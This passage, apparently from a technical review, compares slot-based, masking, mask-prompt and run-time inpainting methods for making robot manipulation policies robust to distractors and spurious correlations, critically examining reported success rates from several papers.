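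With twenty slots, distractors barely reduce the policy's success rate, but its success rate without distractors is lower than with ten slots. Given success rates of 76% without distractors and 46% with them for ten slots, and 61% and 60% for twenty, using twenty slots gives higher average success only when distractors appear in more than about half of the runs. According to the earlier version, Theia did about as well as the slots or better in both conditions, with 75% success in familiar scenes and 65% with distractors.

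Chapin and colleagues give two reasons for the loss in familiar scenes. When there are more slots than objects, the encoder may split an object into parts, such as the handle and head of a hammer. The policy also has to pick out the vectors it needs from a larger set. Another possibility is that the encoder divides scenes less well with a number of slots it wasn't trained on. Training the encoder with twenty slots would test this.

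### New colours and new positions

An earlier experiment by the same group had more favourable results for slots among distractors. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, used SAVi, a video version of slot attention that starts each frame with the slots from the previous one. They created three tasks in the simulator ManiSkill, with 2,000 demonstrations each: pushing a red cube to a target, picking it up and holding it at a set position, and placing it in a bin. They tested three changes separately, with 300 runs each: unseen distractor colours (level 1), unseen background colours (level 2) and different distractor sizes (level 3).

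| Test scene | R3M, pushing | SAVi, pushing | SAVi, picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 88% | 69% | 56% |
| Level 1, distractor colours | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| Level 2, background colours | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| Level 3, distractor sizes | 76% | 56% | 51% |

New distractor colours lowered R3M's success in pushing by 62 points and SAVi's by only 14. At the other two levels, R3M's success fell by about as much as SAVi's or more, but remained higher. R3M scored zero in the picking task, usually because it grasped the cube and then released it in the wrong place. DINO scored zero in both tasks even in familiar scenes, and no encoder completed the bin task.

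SAVi had an advantage in this comparison because its encoder was trained on images from the same tasks, whereas R3M and DINO were pretrained on other data and kept frozen. The demonstrations also contained distractors with random positions, shapes and colours, so the policy had ample evidence that it should follow the red cube, and choosing the right object was relatively easy. The experiment is still a reasonable test of whether slots keep a recoloured distractor from disturbing the cube's features.

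Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, compared encoders more closely in another ManiSkill task, which involved picking up a red cube and moving it to a random target. They used SPOT, a slot encoder with seven slots per camera, built on the same frozen DINO network as the baselines. Across 900 test runs, the policy succeeded 55.0% of the time with slots and 32.6% with DINO's summary vector. The test positions were new but came from the same random distribution as the training positions. Slots therefore seem to help a policy locate objects even without distractors, since the scenes in this task had none.

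The comparison with patches is less conclusive. A policy using 16 patches per camera succeeded in 31.7% of runs, but those patches covered only a small part of the full 196-patch grid and could have missed much of a small cube. With all 196 patches, memory limits forced Li and colleagues to use a single frame and predict one step at a time. That policy succeeded in 1.0% of runs, but they do not attribute the low rate to the number of patches.

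Slots did much worse when the robot had to stack one cube on another, with a success rate of 5.3%. In 72% of the runs examined, the robot never grasped the cube. The arm hid the cube from the main camera during the approach, so its slot disappeared just before the grasp, and SPOT has no memory of earlier slots.

### Choosing slots from the instruction

Even when objects are perfectly separated, a model must still choose the relevant one. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for image classification in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). On crowded synthetic scenes, masks from a segmentation model had an average best overlap of 63.8% with the true objects, compared with 29.9% for the best slot method. When they used the masks to remove misleading backgrounds, it was still difficult to identify which mask contained the relevant object.

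Robot policies that perform several tasks usually receive a written instruction, which can help with this choice. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) uses the instruction while forming the slots. A language tool extracts its nouns, such as "bowl" and "stove", and the system adds "robot arm". CLIP's text encoder turns each name into a vector, which becomes the starting value of one slot instead of a random draw. This gives the slot an advantage in competing for the patches that match its name.

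Training has two phases. The first uses labelled photographs and combines three losses: reconstruction of DINOv2's features, a contrastive loss that matches the image region under each slot to the slot's name, and a penalty when a few slots take nearly all the patches. In the second phase, the slot layers adapt slowly to the robot's images using visual losses, while the policy learns from the demonstrations. The cloning loss does not update the slot layers, so a bowl that happens to correlate with the actions cannot change how the slots form, although it can still influence the policy.

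| Encoder | Meta-World, familiar | Meta-World, changed | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 73.8% | 39.6% | 78.9% | 70.3% |
| DINOSAUR | 73.2% | 46.0% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| STORM | 74.8% | 52.3% | 89.6% | 83.1% |

The results for changed scenes average over new distractors, textures and lighting, so it is unclear whether STORM fixed the weakness of plain slots with distractors. In LIBERO, its success rate was about 10 points higher than DINOSAUR's in changed scenes, but it was already 12 points higher in familiar ones. From familiar to changed scenes, STORM's success rate fell by 6.5 points and DINOSAUR's by 4.1. As with OREO, there is clearer evidence that the method improved the policy overall than that it protected the policy against change.

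Using the instruction may also explain less of the gain in Meta-World than the table suggests. STORM's policy also receives the centre of each slot's region. Without this input, STORM scored 64.4% in familiar scenes and 45.5% in changed ones, no better than DINOSAUR. The paper states that all the object-based baselines received the centres too, but DINOSAUR's scores match those from the group's earlier studies, which describe no such input. If DINOSAUR lacked it, the centres rather than the instruction could account for the whole difference.

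On a real Franka arm, STORM reports success in 55.2% of runs in familiar scenes and 41.9% in changed ones, compared with 40.1% and 27.2% for DINOSAUR. These figures are hard to interpret because several of the familiar-scene percentages, including 22.0% for DINOv2, are impossible with 15 runs on each of four tasks. The baseline figures are also nearly the same as the earlier results from the SO-100, a different arm with different tasks.

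In *SlotVLA*, Hanyu, Chung and colleagues (2025) use the instruction after the slots have formed. Their encoder divides each scene into 16 or 24 slots, and a filter scores every slot against the instruction and passes only the best four to a VLA. They trained the slots on labelled boxes and masks for the objects in each scene, and the filter on labels marking the objects that the instruction names. The table shows success on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks, with and without the filter. In the last two columns, the model also receives vectors that describe relations between objects.

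| LIBERO tasks | Slots, no filter | Slots, filter | With relations, no filter | With relations, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 77% | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Spatial | 53% | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Object | 76% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Long | 11% | 7% | 12% | 31% |

The filter helped in three of the eight comparisons, made no difference in three and hurt slightly in two. The best result on the long tasks was well below the 56% that OpenVLA reached with 256 patch vectors. Hanyu and colleagues point out that four slots cannot cover scenes with many objects. Choosing slots also depends on each slot following the same object over time. Without that consistency, success on the Goal tasks fell from 77% to 38% for plain slots and from 86% to 40% with relations. None of their tests added distractors to the scenes or broke a correlation present in the demonstrations.

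Neither method guarantees that a policy told to fetch the coffee cup will ignore the bowl. STORM would start one slot from the word "cup", which makes the cup easier to find. But its penalty against unused slots makes the other slots likely to represent other things, probably including the bowl. The policy receives all seven slots, and the demonstrations still fit every value of λ. SlotVLA's filter removes most slots but always keeps four. If the instruction names only the cup, the cup and the robot take two of these, and the bowl could take one of the others.

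A stricter filter could remove the bowl, but it would also remove relevant objects that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, "Pull out the book" doesn't mention the second book lying on top, even though that book determined the correct motion in Agia and colleagues' experiment. An instruction to fetch coffee may likewise leave out the light that shows when the machine has finished.

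## Masking the image down to chosen objects

SlotVLA's filter always passes four slots, so it can let through an irrelevant object such as the bowl. Hard masking excludes such objects more reliably. A person names the objects the policy needs, a segmentation model finds their pixels, and all other pixels are blanked before the image reaches the policy. Masks can also be applied to the camera images of a policy trained on ordinary images, but training on masked images prevents the policy from learning from the rest of the scene at all.

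Unlike slots and learned queries, masking settles which object the policy follows in the coffee-cup task. If the mask keeps only the cup and the robot, the policy can only learn the λ = 0 rule, because a person has already decided that the cup matters and the bowl doesn't. The risk is that the person forgets something relevant, such as the light on the coffee machine, and the mask removes it along with the bowl.

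### From a text query to a masked image

*Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. A person types the name of each relevant object. On the first frame of a run, Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, draws a box around the matching object. SAM 2 takes this box as a prompt, returns the object's pixels and uses a memory of earlier frames to follow the object through the rest of the run, even after the arm has briefly covered it. Detectors often miss robot grippers, which are rare in their training data, so ARRO segments the whole first frame, numbers the regions and asks GPT-4o which ones are the gripper's fingers.

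If $S_t$ is 1 on the chosen object and the gripper and 0 elsewhere, the policy receives

$$\tilde{I}_t = S_t \odot I_t + (1 - S_t)\odot B$$

where $I_t$ is the camera image and B is a fixed background. The same processing applies to the demonstrations and the test images.

The choice of background B can greatly affect a policy's success rate. In a simulated cube-picking task, a diffusion policy (which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones) succeeded in 95% of 100 runs with ordinary images, 15% with a plain black background, and 100% with a coloured grid. The black and grid versions used the same masks, and the grid contains nothing from the scene, so missing context cannot explain the 15%. Perhaps the grid provides fixed landmarks that help the encoder locate the cube. The effect also depends on the policy, since OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, scored 50%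 with black and 51% with the grid.

ARRO requires every relevant object to be visible in the first frame, and a mask soon goes out of date unless it is updated. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *HSC-VLA*, tested the effect of an outdated mask on a task where a robot gathers several bowls. Over 50 runs, the policy succeeded 40% of the time without a mask, 10% with a mask computed once, and 72% with a mask updated as the objects moved. The mask computed once did worse than no mask because it could hide objects that had become relevant.

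### Object point clouds and separate images

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations*, present GROOT, which turns the masked pixels into points in space. A person scribbles on the relevant objects in a single frame, and a tracking model called XMem carries the masks through all the demonstrations. A depth camera supplies the distance z of each masked pixel (u, v), which gives its position in the robot's own coordinates:

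$$x = R\left(z\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}\right) + t$$

K describes the camera's lens and sensor, and R and t describe its orientation and position. If someone moves the camera and updates R and t, the cup's points stay in the same place. The points have coordinates but no colours, so new lighting doesn't affect them unless it changes the masks. GROOT also drops random groups of points during training to prepare the policy for incomplete point clouds. To find a new mug, it compares DINOv2 features of the objects in the scene with those of the training mug and picks the closest match.

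The table averages success over three simulated kitchen tasks, with 20 runs per task for each of three training seeds. VIOLA uses object proposals that do not depend on the task, and the masked-patch policy hides random parts of the image during training.

| Test scene | Plain cloning | VIOLA | Masked patches | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 57% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| New lighting, patterned tablecloth | 0% | 18% | 30% | 68% |
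| Camera moved a long way | 0% | 2% | 33% | 58% |

GROOT did no better than VIOLA in familiar scenes, so its advantage is mainly in robustness. The tablecloth had pictures of objects on it, which general object proposals could easily include. The comparison suggests that selecting only the task's objects helps, although GROOT also differs from VIOLA in that it randomly drops points.

*DOCIR* (Emukpere, Deffayet and colleagues, 2025) keeps the obstacles by splitting each camera image into three, which show the robot, the target objects and everything else on the table. The rest of each image is white. Each image also includes its mask as a fourth channel, so that a white object can be told apart from the background. A shared network encodes the three images separately.

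In simulated scenes with three cubes and two plates, where the target changed from run to run, the DOCIR policy picked up the right cube in 95% of runs. A policy that received one masked image per object, plus a learned label for the target, did so in 49%, and a policy using the whole image never succeeded. DOCIR succeeded in 86% of runs with unseen colours, 92% with extra obstacles, and 80% of 30 runs on a real arm. When Emukpere and colleagues put the target and the obstacles in the same image, the policy failed to learn. Giving the robot its own image made little difference. The benefit seems to come from marking which object is the target.

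These policies were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching, grasping and avoiding obstacles. They were not trained on demonstrations, so their robustness is only indirect evidence about causal confusion in cloned policies.

### Marking objects without hiding the rest

Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, use masks to point out objects while leaving the whole scene visible. A DINOv2 encoder first turns the full image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors. The model then adds a learned vector to the cells that each mask covers, so that cell i becomes

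$$s_i = f_i + p_i + \sum_{r\,:\,i \in M_r} e_r$$

Here $f_i$ is the encoder's feature vector for the cell, $p_i$ is a learned code for its position, and $e_r$ is the vector, or prompt, for mask $r$. The sum runs over the masks $M_r$ that cover the cell after they are shrunk to the grid. If the first mask always marks the cup and the second its destination, training can give the two prompts different meanings. Cells outside every mask keep their features. A three-layer transformer then mixes information across all 64 cells, and the average of the resulting vectors goes to a diffusion policy.

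A wrong mask puts a prompt in the wrong place but doesn't remove any visual features from the policy's input. This is useful because the grid is coarse, and shrinking a mask to fit it samples only one pixel per cell. An object narrower than an eighth of the image could fall between the samples and get no prompt, but the policy would still receive its visual features.

Qi and Yang trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task in uncluttered simulated scenes and tested it with objects in new positions, with and without added clutter. Their 2D masking baseline puts the chosen objects and the robot on a white background, and their 3D baseline keeps only the matching points, as GROOT does. RoboGround-DINOv2 gives the encoder the whole image with the masks as extra channels. The table shows success with clutter, then the averages for both conditions.

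| Task | 2D masking | 3D masking | DINOv2, no masks | RoboGround-DINOv2 | Mask prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place cube | 31% | 78% | 34% | 64% | 56% |
| Put can, clear path | 12% | 26% | 59% | 60% | 83% |
| Put can, obstacle | 0% | 3% | 52% | 3% | 80% |
| Pull with tool | 0% | 0% | 13% | 1% | 18% |
| Insert peg | 0% | 0% | 13% | 3% | 21% |
| Long sequence | 1% | 2% | 75% | 60% | 79% |
| Stack with two arms | 0% | 6% | 41% | 67% | 81% |
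| Average, clutter | 6.3% | 16.4% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 59.7% |
| Average, no clutter | 8.1% | 28.6% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 60.7% |

When Qi and Yang added clutter, the policy with mask prompts lost one point on average, while DINOv2 without masks lost nearly ten. Some of the mask-prompt policy's 18.7-point lead in clutter may come from transformer layers that the plain DINOv2 policy lacks. But versions with the same layers and either no prompts or prompts spread over the whole image also did worse than the mask-prompt policy on average, in the three tasks where Qi and Yang tested them. The positions of the masks therefore seem to help, though Qi and Yang do not credit any single component.

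Unlike hard masking, prompts do not solve the cup-and-bowl problem. A prompt makes the cup's position easier to read, which may well make the trained policy rely on it more. But the bowl's position is still in the features, so the demonstrations don't determine λ. None of these tests included a misleading cue from training.

### How much of the gap comes from missing context

The can task is the clearest case for keeping the whole scene. The robot has to put a can in its place, sometimes with an obstacle in the direct path, and only the image shows the obstacle. In clutter, 3D masking succeeded in 3% of runs with the obstacle, and mask prompts in 80%. Without clutter, 3D masking scored 84% when the path was clear and 7% when the obstacle was present, compared with 86% and 83% for mask prompts. Both versions of the task have the same goal, so the 77-point drop is hard to explain except by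 the obstacle's absence from the masked input.

Missing context explains much less of the difference in the overall averages. When the path was clear, the score for 3D masking fell from 84% to 26% after Qi and Yang added clutter. Perfect masks would have removed the clutter and left the policy's input almost unchanged. The clutter also didn't make the task much harder, since the score for mask prompts fell by only three points. Most of the drop probably came from masks that covered the wrong object or missed part of the right one.

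Policies trained on perfect masks from the simulator, but tested on masks predicted by Grounding DINO and SAM, would be especially vulnerable to mask errors. Qi and Yang gave every mask-based method the same masks, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a bad mask does more harm to a policy that sees nothing outside its masks. Qi and Yang point out this weakness of hard masking. It is a reason to improve the masks or train on predicted ones, rather than to give the policy more context.

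The form of the input also matters. The 2D and 3D baselines hide the same parts of the scene, but without clutter the 2D baseline scored 35% on placing the cube and 19% on the can task with a clear path, while the 3D baseline scored 85% and 84%. The 2D version's white background resembles the black one that ruined Mirjalili and colleagues' diffusion policy. In the cube task, 3D masking beat mask prompts with and without clutter, so hiding the rest of the scene can work well when a few objects contain everything the policy needs.

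Hard masking also did badly on tasks where Qi and Yang describe no obstacle. Without clutter, 3D masking scored 0% on the tool task, 8.5% on the peg task, 3.6% on the long-sequence task and 12% on the two-arm task. Qi and Yang suggest that the missing context may include supporting surfaces or another robot arm, but imprecise masks could do just as much harm in a delicate insertion. Keeping the whole scene visible was not enough either. With RoboGround-DINOv2, the obstacle was always in view, but success on the obstacle task was 77% without clutter and 3% with it.

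Qi and Yang also adapted the baselines. Their 2D version of DOCIR deletes obstacles, which the original puts in a separate image, and their 3D version of GROOT keeps the robot's points, which the original removes. The results are therefore evidence against masks that leave out obstacles and contain errors, but they are weaker evidence of how the original DOCIR and GROOT would have performed.

Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, trained the VLA π0.5 to predict masks for the target, its destination and the obstacles while still seeing the full image. They used *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark that puts clutter in the path of the demonstrated movement, so the robot has to avoid it. The policy succeeded in 55.4% of cluttered runs with all three masks and 52.7% without the obstacle mask, the same rate as the original model.

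The share of runs that succeeded without a collision was nearly the same in all three versions: 39.2% with all three masks, 38.7% without the obstacle mask and 39.7% for the original model. The gain therefore did not come from safer movement. The obstacles were visible in every version, so the comparison measures only the value of labelling them. That effect is small compared with the 77-point drop in the can task.

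### Recolouring the chosen objects

A mask can remove the bowl but not the cup's colour. If the demonstrations show only a red cup, a policy may learn to find it by its colour and then miss a blue one. The cup is relevant to the task, but its colour should not change the movement.

Qi and Yang's remedy is masked-region colour randomisation. For each training image, it draws a random colour a and paints it over the selected masks M:

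$$\tilde{I} = (1-M)\odot I + M\odot a$$

All the selected objects in an image get the same flat colour, which erases their texture and shading but keeps their outlines and positions. The colour has no relation to the expert's action, so a policy that relies on a particular colour fits the training data worse. The prompts can still distinguish the objects. At test time, the policy receives the original image.

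When objects had colours absent from the demonstrations, mask prompts with this randomisation averaged 72.5% over the seven tasks, compared with 35.1% for RoboGround-DINOv2 with the same randomisation and 19.1% for DINOv2 with random colours over the entire image. Hard masking again did badly, at 14.2% in 3D and 12.0% in 2D.

Qi and Yang also combined new colours with clutter in three tasks, which helps separate the effect of the randomisation from that of the encoder. DINOv2 averaged about 1% with whole-image randomisation and 19% when only the selected objects changed colour. Mask prompts with the same restricted randomisation averaged 29%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from restricting where the colours change. The exact values are uncertain because, for the two-armed task with mask prompts, the paper gives 20% in its text and 26% in its table.

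Restricting the randomisation to the objects matters most when a colour elsewhere in the scene carries information. In another of Qi and Yang's tasks, a green stove light means the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red light means it should put butter into the pot. Randomising the whole image also randomises the light's colour, which teaches the policy to ignore the light. DINOv2 trained this way succeeded in 25% of runs with a green light and 19% with a red one. Mask prompts with randomisation restricted to the objects succeeded in 88% and 71%.

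The two policies also had different encoders, so the colours may not account for the whole gap. But there is strong reason to expect whole-image randomisation to fail, because it makes the light's colour unrelated to the correct action. Hard masking would fail for a similar reason unless someone included the light among the chosen objects. GROOT would fail even with the light included, because its points have no colour.

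Someone still has to choose which regions to recolour, and including the stove light would destroy the cue again. In the cup-and-bowl task, recolouring only the cup could backfire in a policy without prompts, because the cup's appearance would vary from image to image while the bowl's stayed constant. This could make the bowl easier to locate than the cup.

### When hard masking works in clutter

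Other experiments with hard masking had much better results. *Choose What to Observe* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 3, a segmentation model that takes text directly, to find the robot and the target object. It paints each in a fixed colour on a black background. Recolouring the object makes no difference as long as SAM 3 still finds it, so the policy needs no colour randomisation. The table compares this input with ordinary images for the same kind of policy. The results for changed scenes are averages over two or three variants.

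| Test | Ordinary images | Painted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated grasping, familiar scene | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Simulated grasping, clutter | 15.0% | 93.3% |
| Simulated lifting, new cube colours | 62.0% | 89.6% |
| Simulated lifting, new table colours | 18.4% | 90.7% |
| Touching a marker, real arm, familiar surface | 61.7% | 88.3% |
| Touching a marker, real arm, new surfaces | 23.3% | 82.5% |

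The policy succeeded in over 90% of runs in clutter, compared with 16.4% and 6.3% for Qi and Yang's masking baselines. Accurate masks are a likely reason for the difference. In one simulated task, the original SAM 3 missed the robot completely, and its masks of the target had a Jaccard index of 0.14 to 0.33. After Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on the training scenes, the index was about 0.99 for both the robot and the target, even with new table colours. SAM 3 also produced the masks for both training and testing, so the policy did not have to handle an unfamiliar kind of mask.

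These tasks were simpler than most of Qi and Yang's, and nothing outside the masks affected the correct movement. The black background did little harm, unlike in Mirjalili and colleagues' cube task. However, flat colours hide an object's shape. When the robot had to close a grill in a familiar scene, success fell from 84.0% with ordinary images to 74.7% with painted masks. Painting estimated depth onto the target raised it to 82.7%.

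Masking out a single relevant item can still ruin the policy. When Ding and colleagues masked out the robot as well, success fell from 98.7% to 7.3% on the lifting task and from 74.7% to 5.3% on the grill task. GROOT can leave the arm out, presumably because its policy gets the arm's position from the robot's own sensor readings.

Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by naming what to delete instead of what to keep. A vision-language model (which takes images and text) draws boxes around objects that are irrelevant to the current step. A segmentation model turns the boxes into masks, and the system blacks out those objects. Any object the vision-language model overlooks stays visible, so overlooking an obstacle would do less harm. They processed all 2,100 demonstrations the same way, which again kept training and test images consistent.

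On densely packed supermarket shelves, their system averaged 86.7% success over three kinds of task, compared with 34.3% for a fully fine-tuned π0. But the system also plans its steps and retries after failures, so a narrower test gives a better estimate of what masking itself contributes. When the robot had to stand up a fallen bottle in dense clutter, it succeeded 56% of the time without masks and 80% with updated ones.

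Masks improved success even more in *RADAR* (2026). Across three tasks, a policy working from point clouds succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with masks and at most 10% without them. In the runs without masks, the policy received raw point clouds, so part of the difference may come from an unfamiliar kind of input rather than from the distractors.

Masking can also keep a policy from treating the presence of any object as a cue to grasp. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put one item on a table and asked three VLAs for a different one. The models picked up the item anyway, often in more than 75% of runs. If every demonstration shows a single object and ends with the robot grasping it, a policy can learn to grasp any object in view and ignore the instruction. Vo and colleagues therefore fine-tune their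 VLA on views that keep only the requested object. If that object is absent and the masks are correct, the policy sees no object to grasp.

### Masking the training loss

A mask can also change what a network learns without hiding any of its input. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this in MaskLAM, a method for learning from videos without recorded actions. One network compares frames and summarises the change in a short vector $z_t$, called a latent action. Another predicts the next frame from the current frame and $z_t$. A policy then learns to output these latent actions, and a small set of labelled recordings is enough to translate them into real movements.

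The trouble is that $z_t$ comes to describe whatever changes most, which may be a moving background instead of the robot. MaskLAM therefore counts prediction errors only on the robot's pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1}\,\bigl\lVert M_{t+1}\odot(\hat{o}_{t+1}-o_{t+1})\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the real next frame, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted one, and $M_{t+1}$ is the mask of the robot. Predicting the background better no longer lowers the loss, so training no longer favors encoding the background in $z_t$. Both networks still receive the full frames as input.

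In ten simulated Meta-World tasks with moving video backgrounds, MaskLAM with perfect masks cut the error from 0.309 to 0.088 when recovering the true actions from $z_t$, and raised the policies' success relative to the expert's from 64% to 84%. With masks from SAM 2.1, the error was 0.090 and the relative success was 83%. Even when Fechner and colleagues shrank or enlarged the masks by up to three pixels, which lowered the Jaccard index to as little as 0.4, the error in recovering actions stayed below that of the methods that did not use action labels.

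Fechner and colleagues prefer to mask the loss because masking the input would hide the things the robot touches, such as a cup near the gripper. In their experiments, however, masking the input worked equally well. They explain that the simulated robots' motion depended little on anything outside their bodies, and expect a difference in cases such as a person riding a scooter. The background videos played independently of the robot's actions, so the results show that masks can keep irrelevant motion out of the learned actions. The results do not show whether a policy would ignore a bowl that always stood beside the cup, because the final policy still acts on the whole image.

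## Removing distractors from the camera image at run time

Retraining a large VLA on masked images is expensive, and impossible without access to its weights. Several systems therefore leave the trained policy unchanged and edit the camera image before the policy receives it. Most erase distractors and fill the gaps with plausible background (inpainting). The edited image should resemble the uncluttered scenes in which the policy works well.

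### Erasing only what changes the robot's movement

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA), and tests it on OpenVLA and on Octo, a much smaller policy with 93 million parameters. Both policies are now old. On nine simulated tasks in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), OpenVLA succeeded in 17% of runs and Octo in 14%, compared with 64% for π0. BYOVLA's success rates are therefore mainly of historical interest, but its method for choosing what to erase is still useful to understand.

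At the start of a run, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the first camera image and five worked examples, and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the task. A segmentation model finds the pixels of each one. BYOVLA then tests whether each region affects the policy. It blurs the region if it is an object, or adds random noise if it is background, and compares the policy's predicted actions before and after:

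$$\Delta_f(o_t,r)=\frac{1}{K\,T_a}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t'=0}^{T_a}\sqrt{\langle w\,\Delta a^{k}_{t+t'},\,\Delta a^{k}_{t+t'}\rangle}$$

Here $o_t$ is the image, r is the region, and $\Delta a$ is the difference between the actions predicted from the original and altered images. The sums run over K sampled predictions and the steps of each predicted movement, and $T_a$ sets the length of each movement. The weights w include only the three directions of hand movement, not rotation or the gripper. The score is therefore roughly how far, on average, altering the region shifts each step of the movement.

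BYOVLA erases an object only if GPT-4o has listed it and its score is at least 2 millimetres. Hancock and colleagues first computed scores for irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings. A quarter of the scores were above about 5 millimetres. They lowered the threshold to 2 millimetres after a few trials in their toy kitchen. For backgrounds, they set it at 1 millimetre. BYOVLA inpaints objects, but gives backgrounds a random neutral colour and tries new colours until the score falls below the threshold.

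For a policy with random outputs, such as Octo, the score can be well above zero even if the region has no effect. Suppose Octo's predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.9 millimetres in each direction. Two independent predictions from the same image would then differ by about 2 millimetres on average, enough to reach the threshold. Taking more samples makes this average more stable but doesn't reduce it. Using the same random noise for both images would largely solve the problem.

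### Trials with Octo and OpenVLA

Octo put a carrot on a yellow plate in 67% of runs without distractors. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut lowered its success rate by 40%, apparently in percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it to the original level. With a yellow background instead of the distractors, BYOVLA raised the success rate by about 25 points.

Hancock and colleagues also tried erasing every object on GPT-4o's list without first measuring how each one affected the policy. This did not restore Octo's original performance. In one trial, the robot succeeded when BYOVLA erased the towel, orange and donut, but failed when the version without the sensitivity test also erased the knife and cup. Hancock and colleagues point out that Octo's training data contained many such objects, so a heavily inpainted counter may resemble that data less than a cluttered one does.

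Another version replaced the sensitivity test with Grad-CAM's map of influential regions. It also failed to restore Octo's performance, because it missed most of the distractors that affected the policy. The sensitivity test, which alters the image and measures the change in action, was more reliable here.

The evidence for the sensitivity test is weaker with OpenVLA, which had to put an eggplant in a pot. Seven distractors reduced its success from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 points with or without the test. GPT-4o often overlooked the pot lids on the stove, which probably limited both versions. Each OpenVLA result comes from 15 runs, so a 20-point gain is only three more successes. The distractors also stayed in the same places, and the target moved by only 1 to 3 centimetres between runs, so the experiments provide little evidence about other arrangements.

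Querying GPT-4o takes up to three seconds, and the remaining steps took about two seconds with Octo, which normally produces 13 predictions per second. BYOVLA therefore usually analyses the scene only once, at the start. Repeating the analysis throughout the run did not improve success, but only the robot and the object it handled moved in these scenes.

BYOVLA could make the policy perform worse in the coffee-cup task. GPT-4o would probably list the bowl as irrelevant, and the sensitivity test would show that the bowl strongly affects the policy, so BYOVLA would erase it. A policy that uses the bowl to locate the cup could then no longer find it, even on the familiar counter where using the bowl had worked. The sensitivity test can reveal that the policy relies on the bowl, but erasing the bowl doesn't make the policy rely on the cup instead.

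### Protecting the objects named in the instruction

Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, use the instruction to decide what must stay visible. For "put spoon on towel", their system (CGVD for short) protects the spoon, the towel and the robot. It also needs a list of possible distractors, such as spatulas, forks and knives. SAM 3 segments both groups, and the system erases

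$$M_{\text{erase}}=\text{dilate}(M_{\text{dist}},r_d)\setminus\text{dilate}(M_{\text{safe}},r_s)$$

The "dilate" operation enlarges a mask by a given radius, and the backslash removes the protected area from the distractor area. Because $r_s$ is at least as large as $r_d$, a margin around each protected object also stays intact.

This protection fails if SAM 3 mistakes a spatula for the spoon. CGVD therefore takes SAM 3's confidence scores for both labels and multiplies each candidate's spoon score by 1 plus the spoon score minus the spatula score. It protects only the candidate with the highest result. A spatula that scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a real spoon that scores 0.8 as a spoon and 0.2 as a spatula gets 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28.

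Song and colleagues tested π0 and GR00T, another VLA, on two simulated tasks with up to 18 distractors and 200 runs per setting. With 18 objects similar to the spoon, CGVD raised π0's success from 43.0% to 77.5%. Filling the erased areas with a flat average colour instead of inpainting them reduced success to 56.5%, which removed more than half of the improvement. Without the check for mistaken identity, success was 65.0%, because the system sometimes erased the spoon.

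CGVD also helped when the distractors were other spoons and the instruction specified the one with a green handle. With four distractors, success rose from 57% to 73%. With one distractor, it fell from 74% to 69%, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

On the second task, putting a carrot on a plate, CGVD consistently did worse than the original policy. Moderate clutter slightly improved the original policy's success. Song and colleagues suggest that the cluttered scenes were closer to the training data and gave the policy useful landmarks, and that inpainting sometimes distorted the scene. As with Octo, removing irrelevant objects can make a policy perform worse.

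CGVD takes 4.9 seconds to prepare a clean background at the start of each run, and each prediction then takes 421 milliseconds instead of 317. It reuses this background throughout the run, so the edited image becomes wrong if a distractor moves. The simulator supplied an exact mask of the robot, which a real system would have to estimate.

The instruction specifies which objects to protect, but someone must still list the distractors in advance. Song and colleagues placed the distractors themselves, so they could know which categories to expect. In a real kitchen, anything missing from the list would stay in the image, such as an irrelevant kettle or the light on the coffee machine. If "bowl" were on the list, CGVD could remove the only object the causally confused policy uses to locate the cup, as BYOVLA could.

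### Erasing the target, or clearing the table

Wu and colleagues do the opposite and erase the target. Their method, PCD, compares the policy's action probabilities with and without the target in the image, and favours the actions that become more likely when the target is visible:

$$\pi^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid \hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here o is the original image, $\hat o$ is the image without the target, and α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose the bowl has moved, and the policy gives a 60% probability to reaching beside the bowl and 40% to reaching for the cup. With the cup erased, the probabilities become 90% and 10%. At α = 1, PCD raises the probability of reaching for the cup to 80%. If the policy's output doesn't depend on the cup at all, erasing the cup doesn't change the probabilities, so PCD has no effect.

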